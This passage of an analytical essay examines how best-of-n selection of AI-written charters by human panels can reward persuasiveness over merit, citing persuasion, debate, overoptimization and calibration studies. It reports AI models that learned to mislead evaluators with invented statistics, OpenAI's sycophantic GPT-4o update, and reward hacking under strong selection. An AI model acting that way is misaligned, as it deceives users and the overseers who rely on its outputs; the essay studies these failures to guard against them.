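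Normal distributions can produce this reversal too, if the spread of scores depends on merit. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analysed answers that are either correct or incorrect. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n improves at first, because averages dominate in small batches. In large batches the highest scores come from whichever group is more spread out, and accuracy falls towards zero. They estimate the turning point as

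n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose sound charters score one point higher than hollow ones on average. The standard deviation is 1 for sound charters and 1.4 for hollow ones. By the formula, the best hollow draft catches up with the best sound one when there are about 23 of each. This estimate is rough, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge, because the formula uses the approximation √(2 log n) for the highest score. With the exact value of e_n, the number is about 100 of each. In either case, the proposer should stop well before the two are level.

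Making a score more accurate for some drafts can make strong selection less effective. Kwa and colleagues imagine a score that is unbiased at every level of merit and has only normal errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for every draft, strong selection works well. But if the score has no errors for drafts more than one standard deviation from average merit, strong selection gains nothing, even though the score is now perfect for the excellent and the awful drafts. An excellent draft must then reach a very high score on merit alone, while a mediocre one can reach it through a lucky error, and the lucky mediocre drafts outnumber the drafts good enough to score that high. Gui and colleagues add that if the spread of errors is greatest among the worst drafts, the winner can be worse than a draft picked at random.

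### Which case charters resemble

In a choice among 16 drafts, the result depends mostly on how much the drafts differ in merit compared with persuasiveness, and only slightly on the shape of the tail. Charter drafts written by one model from one prompt may agree on nearly everything of substance, and so differ little in merit. If merit varies only a quarter as much as persuasiveness, the winner of 16 gains 0.11 in merit and 1.71 in persuasiveness, both in units of the spread in persuasiveness. Selection then does net harm if c exceeds 1/16. A proposer could improve the ratio by prompting for drafts that take different positions.

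With hundreds or thousands of drafts, the tails of the distribution start to matter, and there are good reasons to expect thin ones. A charter's appeal is the sum of many small choices of word, tone and order, and sums of many small independent effects tend towards a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues also found roughly normal scores when a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha rated 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. A reader of Neyman's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum adds, in favour of selection, that normal errors hardly matter if true quality has a fat tail, because an option ten standard deviations better than average will stand out anyway. That may be true of health programmes, some of which are vastly better than others, but it is hard to imagine one page of commitments being that much better than the 15 other drafts. A charter can more easily be unusually bad than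 unusually good, because a single clause can be disastrous.

Evidence that errors are thin-tailed is also less reassuring because the errors may not be independent of merit. Kwa and colleagues note that other researchers had found quality falling under strong selection, which should not happen if errors are both thin-tailed and independent. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. One reviewer in the Alignment Forum discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post also objected to assuming independence. The reviewer argued that an expert who reads a proposal normally forms a fair opinion of it, but that superhumanly clever manipulation in the proposal would completely break the link between opinion and merit, in a way that does not resemble random noise. Thomas and Kwa had themselves warned that independence fails in practice, since more ambitious plans tend to have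 larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

A better charter can get less approval than a worse one even without superhuman manipulation. Spelling out who loses from a trade-off makes a draft more honest and therefore better, but may also make it less popular, as with the draft that discloses withholding information.

The opposite view is that appeal to thoughtful readers is itself evidence of merit. The merit of values can't be measured apart from people's considered judgement, so if a wide range of careful readers prefer one charter, calling part of their preference "persuasion" may just be a way of overruling them. Some of what looks like style also has real value, since people can hold an assistant to a clear charter more easily than to a muddled one. Alignment researchers disagree about a related question, whether judging a proposal is much easier than producing a good one. Thomas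 and Kwa call this a crux between John Wentworth on one side and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other.

The normal model can accommodate both views by letting V and P be correlated. The winner's expected merit becomes

e_n × (var(V) + cov(V, P)) / sd(A)

where cov is the covariance and sd(A) now includes the correlation. Take the case where persuasiveness varies three times as much as merit. With no correlation, the winner of 16 gained 0.56 in merit. With a correlation of +1/3 it gains 1.02. With −1/3 it gains nothing, and with −1/2 it loses 0.33, even if persuasiveness does no harm of its own. So if people who write appealing charters also tend to have good values in them, the panel's favourite is a better choice than the simple model suggests. If candour is unpopular enough, it is a worse choice than the first draft.

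A draft's appeal is the strongest evidence of its quality when readers have time to think, know what the other drafts offered, and understand what each clause would make the assistant do. It is weaker evidence when a panel skims 16 documents and scores each out of seven, or when the developer has already trained the drafting model on human approval.

A developer can test part of this before choosing n. An editor could rewrite every draft in the same flat style, keeping each commitment, and a separate panel could rate the rewrites. If the ranking barely changes, wording probably had little effect on the scores. If it changes a lot, the spread of the score differences gives a rough estimate of sd(P). The estimate will be too low, though, because the rewrites keep the original drafts' omissions, which may account for much of their appeal.

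## What experiments show about text selected for human approval

Whether the persuasive drafts are also worse is a separate question from how much wording affects the ratings. The most useful experiments on this come from politics, advertising and reading comprehension. Researchers selected text that people, or models of people, liked or believed, and then checked something the selection had ignored, usually whether the text was true. Truth is only part of a charter's merit, but it can be measured.

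### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models, and in most conversations the model argued for a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

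For some participants, the researchers added a best-of-n step. They first fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. This scoring did not reward accuracy. At each turn, the model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

The researchers tried this on two open Llama models they had trained for ordinary conversation. Selection made the models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat that of a much larger commercial model. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points, or roughly one more false claim in every 45. Selecting for persuasiveness would not have changed accuracy if the two were unrelated, so the fall suggests a slight negative correlation, which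 can make selection harmful.

The effects are modest for such strong selection. Choosing one reply in 12 takes 3.6 bits and has a KL of at most 1.57 nats. Over an average conversation of seven turns, that adds up to 25 bits and at most 11 nats, well above the 5.91 nats for choosing one charter from 1,000. Written text also persuades less than conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about seven points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about ten. If charters work like political arguments, choosing one of 16 drafts should shift readers' opinions by less than 2.32 points.

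Models told to present facts and evidence were more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, while models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less so. Across the different instructions, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at that rate accounts for only about a third of a point, so the reward model probably selected for other features as well.

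Tessler and colleagues worried that optimizing for endorsement would produce short, bland statements, but these results point towards text crowded with specifics. This may be because a persuader argues one side to one person, while a mediator has to satisfy a group. A charter's scoring panel is more like that group, but staff would do well to check a winning draft for both faults.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of persuasive text, not the reason it persuades. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it became no more persuasive. Staff could therefore throw out drafts that misdescribe what the assistant does before the panel rates any, and probably lose little approval.

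On commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the same kind of selection added only 0.63 points on average, and nothing in the first of two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models answer more consistently, which gives the reward model less variation to select from. This agrees with the normal model, where the winner's lead is proportional to the spread of scores. A developer who uses a leading model and one fixed prompt may therefore find that picking from 16 charters does little good or harm. Prompting for drafts that take different positions could widen the spread in persuasiveness as well as in merit. The researchers chose only among replies to the same prompt, and they expect that choosing across prompts would persuade people more.

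### Training on past winners

A developer can also use the panel's favourites to train the model that writes the next drafts. Best-of-16 selection among finished drafts can make a bad draft at most 16 times as likely, but training has no such limit, and the trained model may write things it would almost never have written before.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment (supervised fine-tuning). They detected no gain in persuasiveness (the estimate was 0.26 points), but the models' share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points. A possible reason is that some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, which made fewer false claims than the smaller Llama model, and a model that imitates selected text can also pick up good qualities other than the ones that persuaded people.

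A later experiment found nearly the reverse. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people in the United States read texts on ten divisive issues. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on persuasive arguments increased its texts' effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded earlier readers more, added almost nothing (0.03). The model was an unusual starting point because the researchers had already trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasive text. The two experiments give no basis for assuming that either imitation or preference training is harmless.

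El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what else changes when models learn from an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote two versions of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A third model simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each picked a favourite version, and the researchers trained the writing model on the majority's choice. Each choice was best-of-2, or one bit of selection, and training built about a thousand such choices into the model. Another model checked the texts for misstatements before and after training.

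| Task | Model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model, in points | Misstatements before training | Misstatements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Llama | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

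In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. Across both versions, and including two further harms (populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour), harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. But larger gains in approval did not always come with larger increases in harm. Llama's sales pitches gained the most approval and became barely less honest, while Qwen's gained none and still became less honest. On social media, both models' posts became more popular, but Qwen's became more than twice as likely to contain disinformation, while Llama's became more accurate.

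The abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than this because it sometimes combines results from different models. For example, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The percentages are also relative changes in mostly low rates.

Simulated buyers and voters may not choose as real ones would. El and Zou tested this for the sales task and found that at least some of the simulated buyers' approval carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

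A charter developer who used simulated readers to save money, and trained the drafting model on their favourites, would be doing much the same thing. The errors in the experiment were easy for readers to miss. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product listing did not mention silicone, and one post gave a death toll of 80 where the news story had at least 78. A similar error in a charter might be writing that the assistant "always" does something it only usually does.

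### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

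OpenAI's tests before release did not stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

Those users were in effect a second panel, and they confirmed the choice that earlier users' thumbs ratings had helped to make. Their votes could not correct for flattery because these users enjoyed it too.

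This is a single case without a control group. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It is still the only example here in which a developer optimized a real product partly for approval, saw approval rise and concluded that the result was bad. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release because of expert testers' doubts, even when A/B tests look good. A proposer could likewise let a few experienced readers hold back a popular draft. This would be worth doing before the vote, because replacing a ratified charter might take another ratification, while OpenAI could restore its old model in about a day.

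### When raters cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model for human approval affects how well people judge its output. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on human ratings. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. For example, a program earned a reward for passing two simple tests, because people tend to check programs with simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, or ten minutes for a program.

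Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also got worse at judging correctness. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% on programs and from 42.9% to 58.5% in one version of the story task, which is worse than guessing at random between the two answers. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and slightly more time than before on the programs. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance with invented statistics, and at writing tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried.

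Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the reward model never saw the story the questions were about. The model that answered the questions saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases was too little to work out the answer. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

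Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions of the experiment, without human evaluators. They also accept that optimizing for users' feedback has misled people in real products. But their result is a strong reason not to treat the error rates Wen and colleagues reported as typical of RLHF.

The flaw may nevertheless make the experiment more relevant to charters. When the writer cannot find the right answer and the scorer cannot recognize it, the text can improve only in how convincing it sounds. With the full story, answering correctly became the easier way to earn a reward. A panel that rates charters has no equivalent of the story to consult. Its members know their own values, which gives them much more to go on than the flawed reward model had, but they can't see how the assistant will behave in future conversations. On the parts of a charter that depend on that behavior,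 their position is closer to the flawed set-up than to the corrected one.

### One advocate or two

Judges who can't see the evidence may still do well if somebody argues the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories the judges couldn't read. In one arrangement, a single AI advocate with access to the story argued for one of two answers, and the researchers assigned it the wrong one half the time. In the other, two advocates argued for opposite answers. A program checked the advocates' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones.

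In best-of-16 selection, each advocate wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which had not seen the story either, chose the version most likely to convince the judge. Human judges were right 78% of the time with one advocate and 88% with two. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the figures were 54% and 76%. A judge who always agreed with the lone advocate would score 50%, because that advocate was wrong half the time.

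With one advocate, choosing from more candidates made the judge less accurate, because selection helped advocates for wrong answers more than advocates for right ones. Khan and colleagues think this is because ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left selection more room to improve the defence of wrong ones. With two advocates, selection helped the one with the right answer more, and accuracy rose. For GPT-4-Turbo, persuasiveness stopped improving beyond 16 candidates, possibly because the researchers had also changed a setting that makes outputs more varied. These trends come from AI judges, as the human judges saw only arguments chosen from 16 candidates.

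AI judges may exaggerate the danger of a lone advocate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) notes that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest lone advocates over 90% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned their own judge on human decisions to make it less agreeable, and trained the advocates to win instead of using best-of-n. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points. Training lone advocates did not change it, so the decline that Khan and colleagues saw did not reappear.

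Arnesen and colleagues also tried showing the judge both sides without letting either respond to the other.

| Judge | One advocate | Both sides, no replies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | not tested | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 54% | not tested | 76% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo (Arnesen and colleagues) | 68% | 75% | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between one advocate and a debate came from the judge seeing both cases, and two came from the debate itself. Competition also seems to have improved what the advocates learned. The trained debaters quoted the story almost twice as much as before, while the lone advocates increasingly repeated themselves. With a different judge, the debaters kept almost all of their improvement and the lone advocates kept much less, because some of what the lone advocates had learned worked only on the judge they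 had trained against.

A ratifier who sees only the winning charter is like a judge who hears only one advocate. Printing a rival draft beside it would take little effort and, by these figures, might bring most of the benefit of a debate. The rival has to disagree about something important, because if both drafts commit the assistant to the same conduct, readers can only compare the prose. The proposer has a reason to choose a weak rival, so someone else should choose it or write the case against the winner.

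The benefit of debate is clearest for questions about a text. Arnesen and colleagues note that another team found similar results for reading comprehension but could not reproduce them on other kinds of task. The benefit also depends on the verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, their AI judge became less accurate with either one advocate or two, because advocates for wrong answers could lie more easily.

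### Checkable claims and uncheckable values

Parts of a charter can be checked in the same way. An opponent can quote the clause that lets the assistant withhold information, and anyone can look it up. If a charter includes a promise that the assistant will tell users whenever it refuses a request, the developer can train a model on the charter and count how often the model discloses its refusals. The experimental findings apply fairly well to claims like these. Selection for approval can make the claims less accurate, usually by a little when the choice is among finished texts, and an opposing advocate helps if people can verify what each side cites.

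Nobody has an answer key for whether an assistant should put honesty ahead of comfort. An experimenter can show that people's approval of that principle went up, but can't compare approval with correct answers, as Wen and colleagues did. A proposer could therefore sway a panel without anybody being able to prove it. One could argue that values are still safer than facts, because people can be plainly wrong about what happens in a story they have not read, and it is harder to see how a majority could be wrong in the same way about what it cares about. But people do change their minds about values after a night's sleep or a conversation with someone the policy would hurt.

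Views on the political issues in the Levers study, such as taxation and immigration, rest on both facts and values. Selection moved those views, so its effect is not limited to beliefs that people could look up. The researchers also contacted some participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o without best-of-n selection, and found that between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained.

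A proposer could use this kind of fading as a rough test by having the panel reread the leading drafts a month later, alongside the strongest objections raised, and rate them again. If a draft loses its lead, much of that lead probably came from presentation. A lead that lasts is better evidence of merit, though it could also come from an omission that no reader has noticed yet.

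## Deciding how many drafts to compare

Waiting a month may show how much of a draft's lead came from presentation, but the proposer has to choose the number of drafts long before then. If there are too few, the panel may never see a good one, but too many can lead to overoptimization, where the winner's approval score keeps rising as drafts are added while its merit falls.

### Where merit starts to fall

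Gao and colleagues set out to measure where the fall begins. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They used best-of-n to pick the answer with the highest proxy score, then scored that answer with the gold model.

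The gold score rose at first and later fell. A short formula fitted the results:

R = d(a − bd)

R is the winner's average gain in gold score over an unselected answer, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base distribution. The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at the start, and b sets how fast the proxy becomes less reliable as selection gets stronger. The researchers chose the formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions then held up on batches of up to 60,000.

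The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the winner is worse than a first draft.

Suppose that a = 1, with merit measured in units of its spread across unselected drafts. If b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or about 148 drafts, but 16 drafts already give 90% of the peak gain. If b = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = 1, or about 6 drafts. This peak is lower, and 16 drafts give 87% of it, while 148 drafts give no gain.

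| Drafts compared | d | Gain if b = 0.25 | Gain if b = 0.5 | Gain if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.48 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 | −3.48 |

For a developer who knows only that b is either 0.25 or 0.5, 16 drafts is close to the ideal hedge of about 15, which secures 89% of the peak gain in both cases. Small batches do so well because d grows only roughly as the square root of log n, so the first few drafts cover most of the useful distance. Stopping at half the peak's value of d still gives three-quarters of the gain, and when the peak is at 148 drafts, reaching that halfway point takes only 6.

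A proposer who compares too few drafts gives up part of the gain from selection, while one who compares too many can lose all of it and end up worse off than with no selection. A small n is therefore safer when b is unknown, but not always safe. If b exceeds about 0.74, the favourite of 16 drafts is worse on average than the first draft.

In the normal model, where merit and persuasiveness are independent, b = 0. The winner's lead in approval score, in standard deviations, is then very close to 1.3 × d for anything from 3 to 1,000 drafts, so merit rises linearly with d. If a = 1, the correlation between approval score and merit is about 0.77. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection picks out answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy scores them inaccurately.

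Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more training data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. This is a concern for a developer who plans to replace the panel with a model but has only a few hundred ratings to train it on. A writing model five times larger produced better answers before selection, so selection improved them less, but the peak came at almost the same point. On this evidence, a developer who upgrades the drafting model has no reason to increase n.

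The same rise and fall appears when people judge the results. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a series of summarizers to score highly on it, pushing each harder than the last. People judged that light optimization improved the summaries but heavy optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The researchers also tried best-of-n with ROUGE, a crude score that counts words shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with reward models.

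Nobody has measured a and b for charters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold-model experiment covers the gap between a proxy and the ratings it predicts, but not the gap between those ratings and what people really want. A proposer who scores drafts with a model faces both gaps, and using a panel of real people instead removes only the first.

### Tuning n and softening the choice

If merit rises to a single peak and then falls, a developer can increase n until merit stops improving. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that merit changes direction at most once as n grows, for any bounded true reward. They also show that if merit falls as score rises among the highest-scoring drafts, merit must eventually fall as n grows.

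The theorem as stated is too general, because the curve can turn more than once if mean merit also does along the panel's ranking. Suppose the mean merit of drafts at rank u is u − 1.776u² + 0.924u³, which rises, falls between about the 42nd and 86th percentiles, and rises again. The winner's expected merit then peaks at two drafts, falls to a low at ten, and rises again after that. The swings are tiny here, but a developer who looks only for the point where the curve goes flat could mistake the trough for the peak. Calculating the whole curve avoids this mistake.

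HedgeTune, the calibration method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, does look for the flat point. It needs a sample of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. It converts the proxy scores to ranks between 0 and 1, estimates the average true score r(u) at each rank, and finds the n at which the integral of

r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1)

over all ranks is zero. This is the rate at which the winner's expected merit changes with n. The factor (1 + n log u) is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/n), which is 0.94 when n is 16. So at 16 drafts, a slightly larger batch helps only if drafts in the top 6% of the panel's ranking are better, on a weighted average, than those just below them. A panel's accuracy among mediocre drafts hardly matters at that point.

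Without generating more drafts, a developer can use a modest existing stock to estimate how the winner's expected merit changes with n, the number of drafts compared. Suppose the panel has rated 200 drafts and reviewers have judged the merit of each. The draft with the i-th lowest panel rating would win a random batch of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(200, n), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. Averaging merit with these weights gives the winner's expected merit for every n up to 200, though the estimates become unreliable well before n reaches 200.

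Another option is to keep a large batch but favor the top-scoring drafts less strongly. Soft best-of-n selects each draft with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0, every draft is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three drafts have average ratings of 5, 5.5 and 6 out of seven, their chances are 19%, 31% and 51% at λ = 1, and 2%, 12% and 87% at λ = 4. HedgeTune can set λ too. The right value is the one at which rank and merit are no longer correlated among the drafts likely to be selected, because raising λ further would gain nothing.

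Khalaf and colleagues tried this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy that matched the true score exactly except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen λ raised the average true score by about 10% over best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Soft selection reached the peak and stayed there as n grew. For some proxies that always conflicted with the true score, the best λ was zero.

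All these gains depend on using the true score to set λ, and a robotics experiment suggests that they shrink when one setting is used for many tasks. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a verifier simulated the outcome of each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers put known errors into the verifier, such as misplacing objects by about 10 centimetres, and rescored the chosen movements with an accurate simulator. They ran each of 60 task cases ten times.

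With an accurate verifier, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. With faulty ones it reached only 47.0% on average, and some tasks went badly wrong. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75. Soft selection at 75 candidates then helped as follows:

| Error in the verifier | Best-of-75 | Soft selection, best setting |
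|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each row shows the best result from the four settings the researchers tried, and the best setting differed from row to row. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so its margin of error is over three points either way. Picking the best of four results also tends to inflate the gains (the winner's curse), so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

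Khattar and colleagues also tested a rule that discarded every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe movements that got through still rose, from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because a longer list contained more unsafe movements that the verifier missed. A charter panel that vetoes any draft it finds alarming has the same limitation, because a larger batch contains more drafts with faults the panel does not notice.

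### Whether best-of-n is the wrong rule

Some theorists argue that tuning n doesn't fix the underlying problem, and that best-of-n is a poor rule even with the best choice of n. Their argument comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which asks how close any selection rule can get to the best available results when it has to rely on an imperfect score. The paper measures the imperfection by ε, the root-mean-square error of the score on unselected outputs.

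Two panels with the same ε can differ greatly in how reliably they choose a draft. Suppose merit runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. One panel might misjudge every draft by 0.1. Another might judge 15 drafts in 16 perfectly and overrate the remaining one by 0.4. If the second panel always ranks overrated drafts above the others, its favourite of 16 will be an overrated draft 64% of the time. On average, the favourite is overrated by 0.26, compared with 0.025 for a draft picked at random. In general, selecting from n drafts can raise the average error to about √n × ε. However, a larger batch is also more likely to contain an excellent draft.

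Huang and colleagues show that the n that best balances the two effects grows in proportion to ε^(−2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. A panel ten times as accurate therefore justifies only about five times as many drafts. Even at that n, the shortfall from the best achievable result can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas a better rule would reduce it to order ε. When ε is 0.01, those shortfalls are roughly 0.05 and 0.01. Best-of-n does worse because the only way to find better drafts is to raise n, and the only protection against the panel's mistakes is to lower it.

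The proposed rule sets a threshold, rejects drafts that score below it, and accepts drafts above it with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. A second parameter caps how much more likely any draft can become. This cap does not rise with the number of drafts, so writing thousands more does no harm. In tests on school mathematics problems with 8,192 candidates and a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with an unselected answer, while the new rule left it about the same. With the largest reward model, best-of-n did as well as the new rule or slightly better. Many of the other differences across tasks were not statistically significant.

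Adam Block, one of the authors, has since reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a rule by its win rate, or how often its choice is truly better than a random output from the same model. They measure the score's error by how often it ranks two ordinary outputs in the wrong order. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any rule can be, up to a logarithmic factor. The threshold rule can do much worse than the best alternative. Best-of-n still does worse when n is too large, so they recommend choosing at random among the top-scoring outputs, a method closely related to the quantilizer.

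The two results are compatible because they count mistakes differently. A win rate counts every loss equally. Suppose a procedure picks an excellent charter 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time. The disasters can lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, however bad they are, but they lower average merit in proportion to their severity. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that the earlier proof depends on rare, serious errors and that these barely affect a win rate.

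The argument for win rates is still strong when the proposals concern values. People can usually say which of two charters they prefer, but few could score them 0.7 and 0.4, and a guarantee about average merit means little if merit has no scale. However, a charter that will govern millions of conversations needs protection against rare disasters, and a win rate offers almost no such protection. A proposer could use comparisons to choose n and rely on the growth factor, which is at most 16 for 16 drafts, to limit the risk of disaster.

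### Marking down unusual drafts

If strong selection fails because it finds answers unlike those the scorer can judge, one remedy is to penalize unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with a small neural network trained on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar kinds of text, so the size of its error indicates how unusual an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

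The researchers trained the network only on a small Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems, then tested the method by choosing among up to 512 candidate answers per problem. On new problems of the same kind, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the deduction, it peaked at 82.6% and fell to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks unlike the training problems, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The deduction raised the final accuracy to 11.0%, while choosing the most ordinary answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%.

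The method favored short, correct answers in the required format over long-winded wrong ones, but charters have no required format that goes along with being right. A flattering draft may also be ordinary, since language models flatter readily. Among 16 drafts from one prompt, probably none is strange enough for the strangeness penalty to matter. The unusual drafts may even be the valuable ones. In the compulsory-voting session with the Habermas Machine, the winning proposal was one that no participant had made, and the penalty might have removed it. For charters, it is better to treat a high strangeness score as a reason for someone to read the draft carefully.

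### Calibrating without an answer key

HedgeTune needs true scores, the robotics researchers had an accurate simulator, and the mathematics problems came with answers, but there is no such reference for the merit of a charter. Even for short summaries, human judgements vary. Stiennon and colleagues treated their own judgements as authoritative, yet they agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and their hired labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers warn that judgements like theirs are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what is right, and say that members of the affected groups should help define good behaviour.

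A developer can still look for a slower and more careful judgement than the panel's, and plot that against n. Most importantly, this judgement should not share the panel's weaknesses. Reviewers who are merely inconsistent add noise to the curve, but reviewers who are open to the same persuasion bias it upwards, and even a slight bias can make a loss look like a gain. In the earlier case, persuasiveness varies three times as much as merit, the correlation between them is −1/2, and picking the favourite of 16 lowers merit by 0.33. If persuasive wording added only a tenth as much to the reviewers' ratings as to the panel's, the reviewers would still report a gain of 0.17, and the developer would wrongly conclude that selection was working.

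The most direct substitute is a small group that deliberates slowly. A dozen people might spend an hour on each draft, with someone arguing against it and examples of what each clause would make the assistant do. The debate experiments give some support for this, since human judges did better when they heard both sides. Rewriting the drafts in a flat style before the group reads them would remove some of the persuasive wording. However, a dozen people cannot represent millions of users, and one forceful member can sway the whole group. Running two separate groups would show how much the results depend on who takes part. If the groups' rankings of the same drafts barely agree, neither ranking can support a precise choice of n.

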